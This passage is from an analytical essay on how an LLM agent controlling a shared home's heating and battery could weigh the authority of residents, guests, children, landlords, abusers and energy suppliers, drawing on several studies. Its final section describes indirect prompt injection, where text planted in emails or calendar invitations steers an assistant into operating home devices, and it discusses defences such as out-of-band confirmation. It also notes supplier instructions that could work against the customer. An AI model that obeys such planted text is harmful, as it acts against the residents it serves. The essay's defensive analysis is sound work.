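| A guest wants the spare room warmer | The guest, within the host's limits and until the visit ends | The guest for cooling that room; the host for lasting changes | Very little, unless the host says someone is staying |
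| A child says "turn the heating up" | The child for a small, temporary change; otherwise an adult | A responsible adult, though a child who is cold should be able to stop a reduction | The words, and perhaps a guess at who spoke |
| A resident needs warmth or powered equipment | That resident, or someone with legal authority to decide for them | The same person, for cooling the room or draining the reserve | Only what someone has told it |

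The bill payer has a real but small financial interest in how the back bedroom is heated. In the well-insulated house that Michelon and colleagues modelled, keeping the whole building three degrees warmer for eight hours takes about 2.4 kWh of heat. That costs 72p with an electric heater at 30p per kWh, and heating one bedroom would cost less. The bill payer could reasonably refuse to heat the room to 25 °C, but saving a few pence doesn't justify making someone else sleep in the cold. The agent also needs a temperature sensor in the bedroom, because a thermostat in the hall can read 19 °C while the bedroom is at 16 °C.

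Owning a heat pump gives a landlord an interest in its condition, but not in how warm the tenant is. English law makes roughly this division. Under most short leases, the landlord must keep the heating working, and the tenant has a right to live there without interference. If the rent includes heating, the landlord pays for every extra degree, so the two can agree a temperature range in the lease, but the tenant should still choose the temperature within it. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) lists coercing a tenant over rent through smart controls among its harmful requests for testing agents. The list doesn't show how often this happens, but a landlord with administrator rights could do it with a single command.

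A guest's preferences should expire when the visit ends. One man's Nest thermostat turned a temperature change from his pregnant daughter's visit into a daily schedule, which continued after she left. He would have had no trouble if the change had ended with her visit.

An eight-year-old who asks for 28 °C hasn't authorised it on the family's behalf, but one who says "I'm freezing" has told the agent something the adults in the house may not know. The agent can pause a planned heating reduction in that room and tell a parent. It often can't be sure that a child spoke, or that anyone in the home did. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) describes a Burger King television advert that set off Google Home speakers. At the time, Google used voice recognition to personalise reminders, but not for security.

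The medical case leaves the least room for compromise. Suppose a resident uses an oxygen concentrator that draws 350 W, and the fridge, router and a few lights draw another 200 W. In a power cut, a 4 kWh battery reserve would run them all for just over seven hours. If the agent had sold energy until the battery was down to 5%, the remaining 0.5 kWh would last 55 minutes. No majority of the other residents should be able to approve that sale. The agent can prevent it without knowing the resident's diagnosis by following a rule such as "keep 4 kWh in the battery and this room at 21 °C or above".

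Competent adults can accept a colder room for themselves. But someone who depends on the bill payer for care may agree to one to avoid being a burden, and the agent can't tell that from a free choice. It would be better to settle how cold the room may get in advance, when the person has someone independent to talk to.

### What people say they would allow

In a survey by He and colleagues, 425 Americans each considered one of 22 functions of a connected home and said whether a spouse, a teenager, a young child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should have access to it always, sometimes or never. Averaged over the functions, 93.5% would always give access to a spouse, 18.1% to a visiting relative and 10.3% to a babysitter. For an eight-year-old child, 69.4% said never.

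The researchers used these answers to derive defaults that could cover most homes. Visitors could use functions only while in the house, babysitters could change only the lighting and temperature, and young children would need supervision. Nobody, including a spouse, could delete the log. The Nest thermostat of the time was far less flexible, since it gave an additional user either full control or none.

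But the evidence about heating is thin. The only temperature function among the 22 was viewing a log of past readings, and the study left out high-wattage appliances. Participants also answered as people granting access to others, and a teenager or lodger might have set different limits. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) argues that power works differently among people who share a home but aren't family, so defaults that suit spouses and children may not suit housemates.

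### When one partner controls the heating

Trusting a spouse with everything suits most couples but is dangerous for people whose partners abuse them. In *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who support victims of partner abuse and three who had experienced abuse through connected devices. Participants described 39 instances of such abuse. Hidden cameras and location trackers were the most common tools, but seven interviews included harassment through thermostats, lights, speakers or televisions. In one case, flickering lights kept the victim awake and changing temperatures pushed up her energy bill. Most participants came from the Midwestern United States, and a study of this kind can't show how common such abuse is.

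The head of a women's shelter had heard of abusers turning thermostats up to 100 °F (38 °C), according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers consider restraining orders to stop abusers from using smart home devices*. A protected minimum temperature wouldn't prevent that, so each room also needs a protected maximum.

The victims often couldn't prove what was happening. One support worker said of a woman whose partner was harassing her with a thermostat, "Does she have proof that it was him? No." Devices rarely record which user changed a setting, and an abuser who shares the account can sometimes delete any record that exists.

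A language-model agent could keep a better log, which every adult could read and nobody could erase. But Stephenson and colleagues also found that abusers used the activity logs of alarms, garage doors and motion-activated lights to track when a partner came and went. An energy agent's log should therefore record changes to settings and which account made them, but not movement or occupancy. Even then, an entry such as "heating raised from the kitchen panel at 15:10" would show that someone was home.

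Removing a person's access is just as difficult. Some abusers kept their access to cameras after moving out, which suggests that an agent should cut off anyone who leaves. But the agent relies on the account holder to report who has left, so an abuser could use the same function to lock out a partner who still lives there. Resisting can also provoke more abuse, so the agent shouldn't automatically tell the account holder when someone tries to change their own access rights. A partial safeguard is a wall control that always works between a safe minimum and maximum, regardless of the account settings. The agent will still sometimes receive approval from someone who is afraid to refuse. This approval isn't consent because it isn't voluntary, but the agent can't detect that through logs or prompts.

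### Three simulated residents and one boiler

In *Integration of Large Language Models into Control Systems for Shared Appliances*, Montet, Löwenmark and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could mediate between people who share a heating system. They connected GPT-4 to a simulated boiler and invented three residents with different daily schedules and preferred temperatures of 20, 21 and 22 °C. The 15 tests included ordinary requests, insistent and erratic users, extreme temperatures and a boiler that didn't respond.

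The agent asked for clarification when a request was unclear or several people sent chaotic messages, and it refused temperatures above the system's upper limit. But when a user insisted on a temperature, the agent set it without considering the other users, and some of these settings were far too cold for a building. It also gave no warning when it set temperatures that were within the system's limits but absurd for a home.

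Montet and colleagues conclude that the agent always followed the latest request unless it was completely inappropriate, such as a request for 42 °C. Two residents who disagreed could therefore have kept changing the temperature back and forth. This was partly because the agent was given only the last two messages when it wrote a reply, so it could easily lose track of earlier requests. The paper's closing description of the model as a "robust mediator" is hard to reconcile with these results.

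The researchers suggest giving each resident a personal agent, which would pass only the relevant facts to a shared agent. That would protect privacy and might reduce the advantage of being pushy, but the shared agent would still need a rule for choosing a temperature. The researchers leave open whether it is worse to be too cold or too hot, and who gets to decide.

Newer models are much better at following a rule once they have one. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in simulated workplaces where people of different rank gave conflicting instructions. Several of the best scored about 97 out of 100 at choosing which instructions to accept, on a measure that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. They were still less accurate at carrying out instructions when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from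 94.2% to 86.8%.

Another test required the models to keep confidential information from people without permission to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. In a home, this information could be the medical reason a resident needs a warm room, which is another argument for giving the agent a temperature limit without the diagnosis.

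These tests supplied the ranking, but a home has no equivalent of a chief executive. Yang and colleagues stress that they aren't recommending their fixed hierarchy for real use. They argue that authority should come from an explicit, auditable policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions.

### Four rules for a disagreement

Suppose a house has one heating zone. The owner wants 18 °C, their partner wants 19 °C and a grandmother wants 22 °C.

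| Rule | Temperature | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The owner decides | 18 °C | The person with the most power over the others gets more of it, and may not even be at home |
| The most cautious request wins | 22 °C, if warmth is the cautious choice | One person can set everybody's temperature and bill |
| Average the requests | 19.7 °C | People gain by exaggerating |
| Protect a minimum, here 20 °C, and let the owner decide above it | 20 °C | Someone has to choose the number and pay for it, and disagreements above it remain |

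The cautious temperature setting also depends on the person and the weather. A frail person in January is safer with more heat, but a heavily pregnant woman in a heatwave needs cooling.

If a home's temperature is set by averaging residents' requests, a resident can manipulate the result by exaggerating. In a two-person home where the other resident asks for 23 °C, an owner who wants 18 °C can get it by asking for 13 °C. *Negotiating Comfort* (2025) used a small language model to simulate families sharing a heater. One resident, described as selfish, asked for the lowest possible setting to make the others less comfortable. The researchers wrote that character, so it isn't evidence about real families, but a rule for shared heating has to work even when someone behaves this way.

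Choosing the middle request removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the owner asked for 13 °C instead of 18 °C, the middle request would still be 19 °C. But it would also stay at 19 °C if the grandmother needed 24 °C for her health, because the rule doesn't account for how much an outvoted person suffers.

A protected minimum deals with that problem best, provided it is based on the needs of the most vulnerable person rather than the owner's budget. In the modelled house, keeping the temperature at 20 °C all day instead of 18 °C takes 4.8 kWh of extra heat. This costs £1.44 with an electric heater at 30p per kWh, or about 48p with a heat pump that delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Someone in the household may struggle to pay that, but it is still better for the agent to show them the cost than to save the money by leaving the grandmother cold.

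Above the minimum, residents can often settle the temperature themselves. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, reviewed 541 studies and describe comfort at home as partly a social practice, shaped by norms, empathy and negotiation between the people who live together. An agent that calculates a compromise every evening could displace a conversation in which the residents would have found their own solution, such as one of them putting on a jumper. One of the scenarios in *MAP* (2025), a system for assistants with several users, starts from a temperature of 70 °F (21 °C) that the roommates have already agreed on. In another, a care robot serves residents with conflicting needs in alphabetical order. That rule is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but it always favours people whose names come earlier in the alphabet, so a household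 that wanted an equally simple rule would do better to take turns.

### A supplier that profits from the answer

The agent's provider may also have an interest in what the household decides. Suppose an electricity supplier provides the agent and makes 15p on every kWh its customers export. Selling 3.5 kWh of a battery's reserve would earn the supplier about 53p and the household about £1, but only the household would go without that electricity if the power then failed.

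The supplier could win approval with a message that is true but incomplete. "Earn £1.40 tonight and support the grid" leaves out the cost of recharging and the loss of emergency power. Evidence about energy suppliers' agents is hard to find, but wording affects permission, as Wu and colleagues found when an assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary.

The priority that models give to different people's instructions can favour the energy supplier over the customer. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey both developers and users, except when an instruction is of a kind they must refuse. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the order of priority for conflicting instructions, which puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer, then the user. A supplier that builds an energy agent on such a model is the developer, so its instruction to "recommend exports whenever possible" could override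 a customer's request for neutral advice, unless it broke OpenAI's rules. This order makes sense for a shop's chatbot, which has to follow the shop's policies, but it is awkward for software that people think of as working for them.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents 75 tests of whether an agent stays loyal to the person it represents while talking to somebody with different interests. Some models resisted improper pressure and still carried out their own user's legitimate requests, while others refused too broadly. These results are relevant to a household's own agent negotiating with a supplier, but they are less reassuring when the supplier has written the agent's instructions, because the instructions then include the supplier's interests from the start.

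The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits traders from leaving out material information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. British suppliers' licences require them to treat domestic customers fairly and not to mislead them. It is unclear whether these general rules would require a supplier to disclose its 53p in a prompt. The American rule on agents' loyalty, which requires agents to disclose first, is a better standard. The prompt could read, "You make about £1 and we make 53p".

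Disclosure won't help people who approve without reading. A regulator could also compare how an agent words proposals that profit its provider with how it words those that don't. A household can avoid much of the problem by choosing an agent from a company that earns nothing from the electricity the household exports, though it may have to pay for one.

### An email can't say yes

Everyone discussed so far has at least some claim to be heard, but text that an agent reads in an email or a calendar does not give permission by itself. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and many calendars accept invitations from strangers. An email such as "The landlord has approved 12 °C this week" may be true, but it is only a report of permission, and the agent has to check it with the tenant.

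Under the rule quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should treat instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool results as information, not orders. OpenAI has also trained models to rank instructions by how much they should trust the source, which made them more resistant to malicious text in tool results.

Models don't always keep to the distinction. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that text planted in everyday messages and invitations could lead Google's Gemini assistants to operate home devices. The researchers told Google, which deployed defences against the attack. But writing for the company in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

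Text can also mislead an agent without containing an instruction. If a household lets the agent take departure times from its calendar, a false entry reading "Away until Monday" could lead it to turn the heating down. The agent can reasonably use the calendar to decide when to charge the car within existing limits, but a calendar entry shouldn't be enough to let it lower the minimum temperature, release the battery's reserve or add a person to the account.

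For those actions, the agent can ask for confirmation through a separate channel, such as a notification from the energy app or a button on the wall. The person's answer goes straight to the software that holds the command, so neither the planted text nor the model can supply it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists user confirmation of risky operations among Gemini's defences. Gavish classes it as deterministic, although this guarantees only that the person is asked, and they may still answer carelessly. Ordinary code should write the question, because a model that has read a malicious email might describe the action misleadingly.

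Using a second channel takes longer and means fewer people reply. In the earlier battery example, where people who reply catch half of the mistakes, asking is worth 46p a night if half of the prompts get an answer. If the extra step reduced that to 35%, asking would be worth 29p. Losing 17p a night is too much for routine charging, but it is worth it to protect the reserve that runs an oxygen concentrator.

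The channel for requesting permission also has to reach the right person. Approval through a notification on the account holder's phone shows only that someone with that phone agreed. It doesn't give a grandmother who lives in the home a way to answer. She may not have a smartphone, but she could use a button beside her bed.
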